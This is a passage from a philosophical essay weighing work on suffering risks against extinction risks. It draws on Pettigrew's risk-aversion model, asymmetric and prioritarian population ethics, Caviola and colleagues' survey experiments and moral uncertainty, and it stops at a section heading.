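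Nobody has built hedonium or dolorium, and the only direct evidence comes from animals, whose evolution would explain the imbalance even if pain and pleasure could be equally intense. Equal intensity is a reasonable default assumption, but not a secure one. Averaging over the possibilities can mislead, because the choice of unit determines whether pain or pleasure looks more important. Suppose the worst pain is equally likely to be ten times as intense as the best pleasure or a tenth as intense. The worst pain averages 5.05 if the best pleasure is fixed at 1, but the best pleasure also averages 5.05 if the worst pain is fixed at 1. A small chance that pain is vastly more intense therefore does not automatically justify treating s-risks as vastly worse.

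Another reader of Shulman's post suggested that the amounts of hedonium and dolorium might rise together. If powerful groups cared about creating pleasure, rivals could threaten to create enormous pain to extort resources from them. If no powerful group cared about pleasure or pain, neither substance would have much use. Better values could then make both the very good future and the worst one in the example more likely. Another commenter asked whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

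### Whether value is more fragile than disvalue

Shulman's argument concerns only pleasure and pain. Many people also value friendship, knowledge, beauty and freedom, and believe that a future without some of these would fall far short of the best, however pleasant it was. *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* (Chi, 2024) points out that such people usually still think of suffering as simple. They think extreme pain is enough to make a future terrible, but most of them wouldn't consider a universe of blissfully drugged rats a very good one. If complex goods require more computation than pain, they probably also require more energy. The value of the worst future could then be much further below zero than the value of the best future is above it, given the same resources.

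Gloor, commenting on Chi's post, added that many people want relationships with real minds and would not be satisfied by a machine that surrounded each person with characters invented to please them. This limits how densely a civilisation could pack good lives, but not bad ones, because repetition, isolation and a lack of freedom only make a dystopia worse.

Another commenter did not see why good things should be more complex than bad ones. The opposite of friendship is hostility, and a program that simulates two enemies need not be shorter than one that simulates two friends. The best answer in that discussion was that complex evils exist, but the world can become extremely bad without them. Nearly everyone agrees that extreme suffering is very bad, but people agree much less that anything equally simple is very good. For example, many people think joy is worth less if it comes from a lover's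 deception, but hardly anyone thinks agony matters less because the victim is mistaken about its cause.

The argument therefore applies to people who value complex goods but not to classical utilitarians, who would regard a universe of hedonium as excellent. It also concerns how good or bad a future could be, and another commenter objected that the expected amounts of happiness and suffering matter more than these extremes. Chi agreed, and had said from the start that the argument did not show that anyone should focus on s-risks. In the example, a future worth −1,000 with a probability of 0.5% lowers the value of survival by 5 units, as much as a future worth −100 with a probability of 5%.

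Fragility also affects the probabilities. If a very good future requires many things to go right, 60% looks far too high. *Better Futures*, from the organisation Forethought, develops this idea by treating value as a product of several factors. If there are five factors and a civilisation gets each of them half right, it achieves only about 3% of the value it could have had. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares a mostly great future to a small, distant island that an expedition is trying to reach.

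Suppose, then, that the very good future has a probability of only 10%, the middling one 85% and the worst one still 5%. Survival is worth 9.25, and s-risk work beats extinction work if it moves more than 0.09 times as much probability. But s-risk work now also competes with work to turn the middling future into the very good one. That change gains 95, nearly as much as the 105 from averting the worst future, and there are 85 percentage points to work on instead of 5. Someone who cares about complex goods might reasonably decide that the fragility of value is a reason to promote the best futures rather than prevent the worst.

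Advocates of s-risk work can reply that the worst futures are easier to avoid than the best are to reach. DiGiovanni suggests that a very good future may require many conditions at once, while preventing a massive increase in suffering is relatively simple. This would favour s-risk work even when cutting the chance of the worst futures by one percentage point does about as much good as raising the chance of the best by the same amount.

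### Neglectedness

Daniel counted neglectedness in favour of s-risk work because how much the next dollar can reduce a risk depends partly on how much has already been spent on it. The Effective Altruism Foundation itself later said that the best case for s-risk work rests on strong normative assumptions or on neglectedness. For someone with a symmetric view, the case has to rest mostly on neglectedness.

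A gap in funding could be enough to put s-risks first. Suppose that doubling the money spent on preventing extinction lowers that risk by one percentage point, while doubling the money spent on s-risks lowers theirs by only a tenth of a point. If s-risk work has a fiftieth of the money, doubling its budget costs a fiftieth as much, so the next dollar spent there reduces risk by five times as much. This is far above the threshold of 0.54. The case for putting s-risks first weakens as the field grows, and disappears once s-risk work has a little under a fifth as much money as extinction work. A person with a symmetric view could therefore accept that the next dollar should go to s-risks without thinking that they deserve most of the money.

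Counting only the people who describe their aim as reducing s-risks can make the problem look more neglected than it is. DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarisation. Reducing it may also reduce s-risks, but many people already work on it because they want better government. A donor who prioritises neglected problems needs to find work that others would not do anyway.

Artificial intelligence may offer some tractable ways to reduce s-risks. Many researchers think that making advanced AI do what its users intend is fundamentally difficult, and reducing the chance of failure almost to zero might require changes in how companies develop AI. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing s-risks may require solving only certain parts of this problem, through coarse steering of an AI's preferences. Malevolent people may also be easier to understand and stop than an AI, which could behave in ways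 that are much harder to model. But extra work on steering AI would add little if the parts of the problem that matter for s-risks were so easy and obvious that ordinary AI researchers would solve them anyway, however few people had s-risks in mind.

### Pascal's wager

S-risk work is more like Pascal's wager when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous than when the probability is 5%. A future with a probability of one in a billion and a value of −100 billion lowers the expected value of survival by 100 units, enough to outweigh everything good in the example. People who would not base their life decisions on such a remote possibility may not want to base their donations on it either.

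Daniel's reply, that worries about s-risks have a scientific basis, does not show that s-risks are likely enough to matter. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* addresses this part of the objection, starting with a variant called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for 100 dollars and promises an infinite sum tomorrow. If there is any chance that the stranger is honest, the expected gain exceeds the cost, yet handing over the money seems irrational. One response is to treat extremely improbable events as impossible, although any particular cutoff seems arbitrary.

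The essay does not reject such cutoffs but argues that s-risks are probable enough to pass them, for several reasons. Like Althaus and Gloor, it notes that s-risks could come about in many ways, and it adds that industrial animal farming or authoritarian rule would remain a danger even if digital minds proved impossible. Cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before. New technology also creates new ways to cause harm, as nuclear fission did in the twentieth century, and a much larger population would contain more potential victims.

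These are reasonable grounds for thinking that the probability is not negligible, but each has a drawback for someone with a symmetric view. If there are many routes to disaster, blocking any one of them achieves less. In the earlier illustration with ten independent routes, completely blocking one would lower the total risk only from 18% to about 17%. DiGiovanni's case for concentrating on the worst outcomes assumes instead that a relatively small set of factors accounts for much of expected future suffering. The two claims are compatible if the many routes share a few causes, such as the values of whoever controls powerful technology. If they don't, having many routes makes s-risks both more likely and harder to prevent.

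The argument from population has a similar weakness. The Center for Reducing Suffering correctly observes that in a large enough population, a disaster affecting a tiny fraction of individuals could still involve astronomical suffering. Such disasters may be the most likely kind of s-risk. But if the rest of the population is happy, the result resembles the future with 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, where s-risk work has to shift 67 times as much probability as extinction work. A broad definition makes s-risks more probable partly by including futures that are very good on a symmetric view.

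Anyone who uses a probability cutoff also has to decide what to apply it to. If a person ignores probabilities below one in a million, and there are 100 separate routes to an s-risk, each with a chance of one in two million, then every route falls below the cutoff even though their combined chance is about one in 20,000. If the person applies the cutoff to the difference that a single donation makes, extinction work may fall below it too, because one donor is very unlikely to be the reason that humanity survives. The Pascal objection therefore gives longtermists a reason to prefer extinction work only if they apply the cutoff to the probability of the outcome itself, and only if s-risks as a group turn out to be extremely improbable.

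### Risk aversion as a second route

The example so far has used expected value, but someone who values happiness and suffering equally might still prefer to avoid risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems quite rational.

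Pettigrew uses a rule devised by the philosopher Lara Buchak to allow for such choices. One way to apply it is to begin with the value of the worst outcome and then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. For survival in the example, this gives

−100 + *r*(0.95) × 105 + *r*(0.60) × 95.

There is a 95% chance of at least the middling future, which is 105 units better than the worst, and a 60% chance of the very good future, which is another 95 units better. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the total is again 56.75. A risk-averse person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*² instead. Then 0.95 becomes 0.9025, 0.60 becomes 0.36, and survival is worth only about 29. The worst future's value is still −100, but its weight rises from 5% to nearly 10%. A person can therefore keep a symmetric view of what is good and still give bad outcomes more weight when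 choosing.

The rule also makes s-risk work more valuable. Moving one percentage point from the worst future to the middling one raises 0.95 to 0.96. The square rises from 0.9025 to 0.9216, and the difference times 105 is about 2.01, compared with 1.05 before. S-risk work gains less relative to extinction work than these figures imply, because the fall from 56.75 to 29 compares certain survival with certain extinction, while actual projects shift probabilities slightly. If the probability of extinction starts at 10%, cutting it to 9% is worth about 0.61 under the squared rule. S-risk work is then worth more if it moves more than about 0.30 times as much probability, down from 0.54.

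If the worst case is more severe, at −1,000, survival is still worth +11.75 in expectation, but its value under the squared rule is about −59. This result is more disturbing because a risk-averse person with a symmetric view would then have to prefer certain, painless extinction.

Pettigrew reached a similar conclusion in a model where the best and worst futures are equally far from zero. He gave humanity a one in 100,000 chance of surviving for a billion years in great happiness, worth 10<sup>19</sup> units, and a one in 10 million chance of surviving as long in unremitting misery, worth −10<sup>19</sup>. It has a one in 100 chance of going extinct within a century, worth 10<sup>4</sup> units, and otherwise has a middling future, worth 10<sup>11</sup>. A donor could do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or give to a Quiet End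 Foundation that peacefully and painlessly raises it by the same amount.

By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is easily the best choice, with a gain of about a billion units over doing nothing. With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, the order reverses and the Quiet End Foundation comes first. This is only moderate risk aversion, the degree Sheila would have if she thought an even chance of 100 new species was about as good as a guarantee of 35. The order reverses because the function sharply reduces the weight of very small chances of good outcomes. The weight of the happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises from one in 10 million to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future therefore gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely.

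For exponents of 1.5 or more, the result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but other changes can overturn it. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would prefer the Happy Future Fund. A donor with an exponent of 1.6 would still prefer the Quiet End Foundation even if that future were 8 times as valuable. The ranking of the two charities may also change if both spend some of their money on improving the future in case extinction is avoided.

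An expected-value longtermist may answer that risk aversion is acceptable in birdwatching but not in ethics. Pettigrew replies that consequentialism is a theory of which outcomes are best, and that deciding how to act under uncertainty requires a further theory. He also argues that even people who enjoy risk should be cautious on behalf of others. In his example, the leader of eight climbers roped together must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back because a fall would seriously injure everyone. If most people are risk-averse, the same principle may require a donor to choose cautiously for future generations.

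The climbing example shows why the wishes of cautious people deserve extra weight when others impose a danger on them, but it is a poor model for ending humanity. Turning back leaves all eight climbers alive and able to climb another day, whereas the Quiet End Foundation would work to bring about the deaths of people who want to live. Pettigrew expected many readers to treat his conclusion as a reason to reject longtermists' consequentialism or their view of what is good, and he did not say which conclusion they should draw. He hoped the paper would not change where anyone gave money.

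His result is still awkward for s-risk advocates. Risk aversion gives them a reason for concern that is compatible with a symmetric view, but it can also lead back to Smart's benevolent world-exploder, which they had hoped to avoid by rejecting negative utilitarianism.

The advocates have a better option than any of the three in the model. The Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one part in 100,000, and it lowers the probability of the happy future by the same proportion. A charity that reduced the miserable future's probability by the same amount, but left people with the middling future instead, would do better under the risk-averse rule without sacrificing any chance of happiness. A risk-averse donor who could find such a charity would have no reason to give to the Quiet End Foundation. The rule would still rank the foundation above doing nothing,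 though, and a critic could cite that as a link between s-risks and world destruction.

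## Pluralist and asymmetric views that are not negative utilitarian

The donors in Pettigrew's model value happiness and suffering equally and become cautious only when they have to choose. Many people who are not negative utilitarians reject this symmetric view. They may think that creating a happy person does no good, that the worst off should come first, or that rights matter as well as wellbeing. If these views also support prioritizing s-risks, advocates of reducing s-risks have a good answer to critics who think only negative utilitarians would worry about them.

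### Gloor's ranking of futures

In 2018 Gloor proposed sorting moral views by their practical implications. On a downside-focused view, the main priority is making bad futures less likely, while on an upside-focused view it is securing very good ones. To tell them apart, he imagined four futures of equal length. In "business as usual", life on Earth continues as it is, with its poverty, disease and factory farms. In "astronomical suffering", a civilisation fills space with minds, 90% of which suffer at medium intensity and 10% strongly or unbearably. In "small paradise", suffering ends and everyone on Earth is always happy. "Astronomical paradise" extends this across many galaxies.

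These futures rank in roughly the same order under most views, so Gloor compared the distances between them. A view is downside-focused if it implies a larger gap between astronomical suffering and business as usual than between the Earth-bound futures and astronomical paradise. Suppose that medium suffering is worth −50 for each being, unbearable suffering −100 and the happiness of paradise +100. Astronomical suffering then averages −55. One planet is tiny compared with a settled universe, so both Earth-bound futures are worth about 0.

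| View | Astronomical suffering | Business as usual | Small paradise | Astronomical paradise | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −55 | About 0 | About 0 | +100 | Upside-focused |
| Suffering weighs ten times as much | −550 | About 0 | About 0 | +100 | Downside-focused |
| Creating happy people has no value | −55 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Downside-focused |

On these numbers, a view becomes downside-focused once suffering weighs a little less than twice as much as happiness. But the scheme treats the four futures as equally likely, which Gloor did not believe. He guessed that a realistic version of astronomical paradise was about 40 times less likely than the wide range of space-settling futures with much less happiness, and he thought that futures as bad as astronomical suffering were also very rare. In practice, he was confident in calling a view downside-focused if it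 made reducing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best happiness. He found the priorities of views with lower ratios less clear.

Gloor also considered a flawed paradise in which 1% of lives are constantly miserable. It ranks close to astronomical paradise on an upside-focused view, near business as usual on a weakly downside-focused view, and well towards astronomical suffering on a strongly downside-focused view.

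Calling a view downside-focused does not quite establish that it gives priority to reducing suffering risks. Like DiGiovanni, Gloor argued that averting the worst futures prevents far more suffering than turning ordinary futures into paradises. But if nobody knows how to avert the worst futures, someone with a downside-focused view has to work on something else.

### Views on which extra happiness adds nothing

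The procreation asymmetry is the view that creating a miserable person is bad, while creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. Almost everyone in astronomical paradise would be a new person, so on this view the paradise is hardly better than business as usual, while astronomical suffering is no less bad. This nearly guarantees the priority claim among ways of shaping the far future. Gloor noted, however, that if people alive now could live extremely long and happy lives, securing those lives might matter more, because these people already exist.

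The main difficulty is saying what "neither good nor bad" means. Suppose Ann could have a good life, have an excellent life or never exist. If creating her with either life is as good as not creating her, the two lives must be equally good, but the excellent one is plainly better. Defenders can answer that a world with Ann and a world without her are not comparable, rather than equally good. Greaves has still called it remarkably difficult to build an acceptable theory of this kind of neutrality. Gloor avoided the problem by giving up on a complete ranking of populations. Morality would then only limit how people may create new beings, and existing people would otherwise shape the future according to their own goals.

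The world-destruction objection also arises for the asymmetry. The future will almost certainly contain some miserable lives, and if happy lives count for nothing, nothing seems to outweigh the miserable ones. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues note in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) that some philosophers have therefore claimed that the asymmetry favours human extinction, though others dispute this.

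Antifrustrationism, which the philosopher Christoph Fehige defended, applies a similar idea to desires. A frustrated desire is bad, but creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good. If someone gives you a craving for peanuts and then a bag of peanuts, you are no better off than before. A universe of satisfied beings is therefore no better than an empty one, so the only long-term goal left is to prevent bad futures. These futures are not quite the same as s-risks, because a being might have frustrated desires without suffering. The view's most troubling implication is that if a person gets everything she wants except a window seat, it would have been better if she had never existed, because nothing in her life can make up for that one frustrated desire. Häyry's revised negative utilitarianism, which starts from frustrated needs, is closely related.

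Tranquilism, a view about experiences that Gloor has defended, implies that an experience is bad to the extent that the person craves a change in it, and that intense pleasure is no better than contentment. In *A phenomenological argument against a positive counterpart to suffering*, Vinding (2022) describes the usual argument for such views, which is that when we think we feel neutral, we are often slightly bothered or dissatisfied, and a pleasure that seems to lift us above neutral only relieves that discomfort. If so, filling space with blissful minds achieves nothing, and s-risks easily take priority. But the argument succeeds only if every pleasure works this way. Many people who feel no discomfort still think that a moment of love or meaning would improve their state, and a tranquilist has to say they are mistaken either about how they felt before or about what has improved.

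### Priority to the worst off, and pluralism

Unlike these views, prioritarianism does give value to creating happy people. It is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to write this down is to give a life with welfare *w* the moral value

*v*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−*w*/*k*</sup>,

where a smaller *k* gives more priority to the worst off. A life at 0 has no value either way, and a life at −100 is bad by e<sup>100/*k*</sup> times as much as a life at +100 is good. If *k* is 50, that is about 7.4 times, and if *k* is 200, it is only about 1.6 times.

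Gloor thought prioritarianism would most likely be downside-focused unless the priority was rather mild. A ratio of 7.4 is well below the 100 or more that he wanted from other views, so his conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The ratio still makes a large difference in the previous section's example, where the worst future had a 5% probability. If that future counts 7.4 times as heavily, s-risk work does more good than extinction work once it shifts about one-thirtieth as much probability. On a symmetric view, it would have to shift about half as much. A prioritarian therefore has a good case for putting s-risks first, but still has to know something about tractability.

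Prioritarians can also avoid Ord's objection to weak negative utilitarianism. If someone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, her life goes better, and a prioritarian can be glad of it. But a similar problem arises when she takes a risk. Suppose a gamble gives her an even chance of a life at +30 or −20. It is good for her on average, but with *k* at 50 the moral values of the two outcomes are about +0.45 and −0.49, so a prioritarian who averages them must oppose the gamble. It is hard to see on whose behalf they would oppose it, since she is the only person affected.

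Pluralists think that several things make a future good, such as happiness, knowledge and friendship, and that several make it bad, such as suffering and the violation of rights. How much priority s-risks get depends on how these are weighted. A pluralist view on which preventing suffering dominates supports the priority claim, but a critic can fairly ask why it should dominate. Giving equal weight to creating a utopia and preventing suffering supports giving s-risks a share. Adding values can also make suffering matter less. Caviola and colleagues mention Van Gogh, whose life may have contained more suffering than happiness and still have been worth living because of what he achieved. Someone who accepts this may also think that a civilisation's achievements can make up for its suffering.

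Rights seem more favourable to s-risk advocates, because many people believe in a strong duty not to violate rights but no comparable duty to create many people who enjoy them. Ord has argued that people who are not consequentialists should be particularly concerned to prevent extinction. Gloor replied that they would certainly not welcome extinction, but would more naturally focus on catastrophes that humanity itself might cause. Gloor's reply is plausible for people who want to minimise rights violations. But a right can also be a limit on one's own conduct, in which case a person who has never tortured anyone has respected the right against torture, whatever happens elsewhere.

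### Diminishing value

On another kind of view, each extra happy life adds less value as the number of happy lives grows, while extra miserable lives keep their full weight. Vinding discusses this view in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* and reports that the philosopher Thomas Hurka found it plausible that happy lives have diminishing value, and seemed sympathetic to the idea that the badness of suffering diminishes less or not at all. Derek Parfit wrote that "the badness of extra suffering never declines".

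Suppose that *h* billion happy lives are worth 10*h*/(10 + *h*), so their total value can never exceed 10, while each billion miserable lives is worth −1. If 99% of people are always happy and 1% are miserable, the results are as follows.

| Population | Happy lives | Miserable lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | +5.0 | −0.1 | +4.9 |
| 100 billion | +9.1 | −1 | +8.1 |
| 1 trillion | +9.9 | −10 | −0.1 |
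| 10 trillion | +10.0 | −100 | −90.0 |

A view like this suits s-risk advocates well. It implies that a world the size of ours is good and does not deny the value of ordinary happiness, but on a cosmic scale it is strongly downside-focused, even about a future in which 99% of people flourish. Mixed futures, which are of little concern on a symmetric view, become some of the most important ones to prevent or improve.

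Parfit rejected the view because of the same feature. He imagined an enormous population in which nearly everyone has an excellent life and only one person in ten billion has a life of suffering that is not worth living. If the value of happiness has a limit and the badness of suffering does not, a large enough population of this kind is very bad. His version applied the limit to each period separately, so the same lives would be very good if spread over many centuries. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion. An advocate could make timing irrelevant by applying the limit to all of history, but copying a good world, with its few unhappy people, would still eventually make things terrible, even though no individual would be worse off than before.

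### Consent and imposed risk

A person can also object to risking astronomical suffering without ranking possible futures. In ordinary life, it is wrong to expose other people to a serious risk of agony just because the average result would be good. A researcher may enrol a volunteer in a dangerous drug trial, but may not enrol someone secretly, even if most participants benefit. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient to save her life, but may not put her through a painful operation to improve her singing voice. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has used a similar distinction, between preventing harm and conferring a pure benefit, to argue that creating a person is morally more troubling than we usually assume.

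People who create digital minds, or send out machines that will create them, would impose a risk of this kind on minds that cannot consent in advance. Those minds also do not need rescuing, since never existing harms nobody. So the creators cannot excuse the agony of some by pointing to the happiness of others, and they should wait until the risk is very small. The argument leaves open whether suffering outweighs happiness. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) likewise has separate chapters on the idea that happiness is the absence of suffering and the claim that creating happiness at the price of suffering is wrong. A person can accept the second without the first.

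The obvious objection is that all parents impose the risk of a terrible life on a child who hasn't consented. Most people think this is permissible because the risk is modest and the parents will look after the child. If they are right, consent is not an absolute requirement, and the argument needs an account of how much risk is too much. Any reasonable account would surely rule out a 5% chance of filling space with extreme suffering, but it might allow a future in which one mind in a billion suffered.

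Even if the argument succeeds, it mainly supports prohibitions. Gloor compared intuitions like these to Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a happy city whose prosperity depends on the misery of one child. Some citizens who learn this refuse to take part and walk away, but the child stays where it is. Someone with only this objection to s-risks could satisfy it by never building dangerous machines. They would need a further duty to protect others to justify spending money to stop anyone else from building them.

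### What people say about happy and unhappy populations

Philosophers disagree about nearly all of these views, so advocates have also looked at what other people think. Caviola and colleagues ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in the United States. In one, they divided 474 people into two groups. The first group considered a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love while the others always felt as if they were being tortured. On average, this group thought about 76% of the inhabitants would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The second group considered a world where everyone had both feelings at different times, and thought about 75% of each life would have to be happy.

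Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so someone with a symmetric view could give the same answer. The researchers therefore told another 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average share of happiness required fell to about 62% of people, or roughly 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one, and 60% of each life. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants thought that 50% or 51% was enough. So the average person gives suffering somewhat more weight, but a large minority agrees with the classical utilitarian.

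The asymmetry disappeared when the researchers asked about adding one person to a world. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), 157 participants gave an average of 5.06 to adding an extremely happy person to a world of a million neutral people and 3.08 to adding an extremely unhappy one, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. A second experiment with 369 people found the same symmetry for an empty world and for a world of 10 billion. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, only 15% thought that a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, was morally relevant to a couple's decision to have the child. These results are evidence against popular support for the procreation asymmetry, antifrustrationism and tranquilism, since participants generally thought that creating happy people is good.

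In the experiment most useful to s-risk advocates, 789 people compared smaller and larger civilisations that would last for millions of years. The researchers randomly assigned each person to consider either happy or unhappy civilisations, then asked everyone about neutral ones. Participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

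| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

People preferred 10,000 happy inhabitants to 1,000, but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. Their median ideal population for a happy civilisation was only 1.5 million. They always preferred the smaller of two unhappy civilisations, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The researchers called this "asymmetric scope sensitivity", and it looks much like the view that the value of additional happy lives diminishes but the badness of additional miserable lives does not.

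In a pilot study with 172 people, the asymmetry was far larger. Participants considered a new world in which 10 people generally suffered, and said how many generally happy people it would need before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1.

### From survey answers to public priorities

Vinding concluded from these results that people generally value preventing worst-case outcomes more than creating best-case ones. He argued that if democratic institutions really represented their citizens, they would make preventing futures with huge miserable populations a priority, and a higher one than creating a huge happy population. He also cited a 2017 survey by the Future of Life Institute, in which roughly a third of 14,866 respondents chose minimising suffering as the top aim for a future civilisation, more than chose any other aim. In a survey of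 99 people, about 45% said that no number of extra happy years would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering.

Vinding acknowledged that none of the civilisations was astronomically large, and he asked for studies of ones that were. He expected the asymmetry to persist or grow at that scale because it had grown as populations rose to 10 billion. But between the smallest and largest comparisons, the rating for neutral civilisations fell by 1.17 points, more than the 0.72-point fall for unhappy ones, so people may simply dislike very large populations, regardless of how happy they are. This comparison is crude, since ratings for unhappy civilisations were already near the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall. People did object to misery more than they welcomed happiness, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to neutral civilisations, but the trend that Vinding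 extended to cosmic scales may have little to do with suffering.

Vinding also acknowledged that worries about overpopulation might have affected the answers. The researchers had told participants that each civilisation had several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources, and excluded those who did not accept this, but several of the remaining participants mentioned overcrowding. An ideal of 1.5 million people, fewer than live in many cities, is difficult to explain without such worries. The instructions also left open whether other humans existed elsewhere, so participants could choose the smaller civilisation without wanting humanity as a whole to be small.

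The effects of wording are more serious. Depending on the question, people seem to give a unit of suffering 1, 1.6, 3 or 100 times the weight of a unit of happiness. Vinding suggested that the pilot's ratio might reflect how people would feel about populating new worlds. It may instead reflect reluctance to push the button oneself, since people often refuse to cause harm even when they think the result would be better. In the previous section's example, survival is worth about +47 if suffering weighs 3 times as much as happiness, and about −438 if it weighs 100 times as much. The wording can therefore determine whether the average American's answers favor humanity's survival or its painless extinction.

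Participants also did not compare preventing a miserable civilisation with creating a happy one, because each person saw only one kind in the main task. Nobody asked them about probabilities, taxes or other ways a government might spend the money, and a voter can think an outcome dreadful but still want the budget to go to hospitals.

Some of the answers would also be alarming if they guided policy. In another experiment, about half of the 482 participants compared 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with a world containing the same 1,000 people and 1,000 more at −90. They tended to prefer the second, apparently because its average was better. Taken at face value, this is a reason to create astronomical numbers of people in agony, provided that others are in slightly worse agony. Vinding can hardly treat the public's judgment about large miserable populations as authoritative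 in one experiment and ignore it in the other. However, participants rejected adding unhappy people when asked about it in the abstract, and in several tasks they gave more weight to total welfare when told to reflect.

Caviola and colleagues warned against drawing moral conclusions directly from such intuitions. They tentatively suggested, however, that many people might, on reflection, support a view that makes vast numbers of happy people extremely desirable, which is nearly the opposite of Vinding's emphasis. Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, uses the same experiments to ask whether suffering predominates. People around the world rate their lives at about 5.3 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, but the global balance becomes negative if scores from 0 to 4 count double. Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the experiments for The Unjournal,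 thought the experiments were a strong start but wanted further work before anyone claimed to know what the general population believes.

The modest part of Vinding's case still holds. Giving suffering some extra weight is a common view, so critics cannot dismiss concern about s-risks as limited to fanatics. The surveys do not show that ordinary people would put s-risks first, but Vinding did not claim that a priority is right because it is popular.

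### How far these views are from negative utilitarianism

The surveys also pose a problem for advocates who want to abandon negative utilitarianism entirely. Someone who values happiness but gives suffering two or three times the weight holds something close to what Ord called weak negative utilitarianism. Contestabile describes the participants' position as a moderate negative utilitarianism. If so, the surveys suggest that concern about s-risks doesn't depend on the absolute or lexical forms of the theory, but also that a mild form of it is rather popular.

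Whether the world-destruction objection applies to a view depends more on how much weight the view gives suffering than on whether it is called negative utilitarian. In the previous section's example, survival has a negative expected value once suffering counts more than about 12 times as much as happiness. A pluralist or prioritarian who gives suffering more weight than that ranks painless extinction above survival, just as a negative utilitarian would. One who gives it less weight does not, but needs more evidence that s-risk work is tractable before putting it first. Antifrustrationism and tranquilism are more vulnerable to the objection, because they give happiness no value that could outweigh even a little frustration or craving.

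Someone can rank an empty world above ours without being willing to empty ours. Gloor thought morality included respect for other people's goals as well as care for those who suffer, and most people's goals require humanity to continue. Someone who accepts both parts can be a tranquilist about value and still condemn Smart's ruler. The argument from consent rules out the ruler's act directly, since he kills people without asking them. The view with diminishing value also implies that he shouldn't use the weapon, at least while humanity is small and mostly happy, though it might imply that he should keep people from settling the galaxy.

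Colleagues who work against extinction may find this only partly reassuring. Gloor concluded that, on downside-focused views alone, preventing extinction from causes other than AI was unpromising and possibly harmful, because survivors might colonise space. He also said that people with such views should not increase the risk of extinction, but a biosecurity researcher who believes him could still notice that, on those views, her work might be making the future worse.

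## Moral uncertainty

A researcher may not know whether to accept a downside-focused view. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, cite a series of impossibility theorems showing that every theory about the value of creating people has some implication that most people find hard to accept. They conclude that any honest inquirer has to be uncertain about which theory is correct.

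Advocates of s-risk work can argue from moral uncertainty. Their argument requires only accepting that preventing suffering might matter more than creating happiness. How strongly it supports s-risk work depends on the rule a person uses for acting on several moral views at once.

### Expected moral value

Following only the moral theory one finds most likely can go badly. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (Rozendal, 2019) gives an example in which Jenny has 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. Option A is worth 100 on the likelier theory and −100 on the other, and option B is the reverse. Option C is worth 99 on both. If Jenny follows the likelier theory, she has to choose A, which is worth one unit more than C on that theory but has a 49% chance of being horrific.

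MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, add that a person's favourite theory can change just because the person divides theories up differently. Suppose someone has 40% credence in a symmetric view and 60% in the claim that creating happiness has no value. The second is the favourite. If the person then splits the 60% evenly between antifrustrationism and tranquilism, the symmetric view becomes the favourite, with 40% against 30% for each of the others, although the person is exactly as doubtful about the value of happiness as before.

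The main alternative is to maximise expected moral value. For each option, one multiplies its value on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results. Jenny's options then score 2, −2 and 99, so she chooses C. MacAskill and Ord note in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) that people often treat this rule as the default, although hardly anyone had argued for it. The rule is appealing because it treats moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty. People lock their bicycles even if they think theft is unlikely, because locking a bicycle is much less trouble than losing one.

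The rule works only if the theories share a scale. Greaves and Ord compare 4 people with an average wellbeing of 50 to 16 people with an average of 25. On the Average View, which values a population by its average wellbeing, the smaller population is better by 25. On the Total View, which values it by the sum, the larger is better by 200. With equal credence in each view, the larger population has the higher expected value, by 87.5. But the Average View doesn't fix the size of its units. Multiplying all its values by a million leaves its ranking of populations unchanged, but gives the smaller population the higher expected value, by about 12.5 million.

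Some philosophers conclude that theories cannot be compared in this way. Others look for something two theories agree on and use it to set the scale. For example, someone who thinks only people alive today matter can agree with a believer in the Total View about the value of curing a living patient, and disagree only about whether future patients count too.

### The simplest case for s-risks

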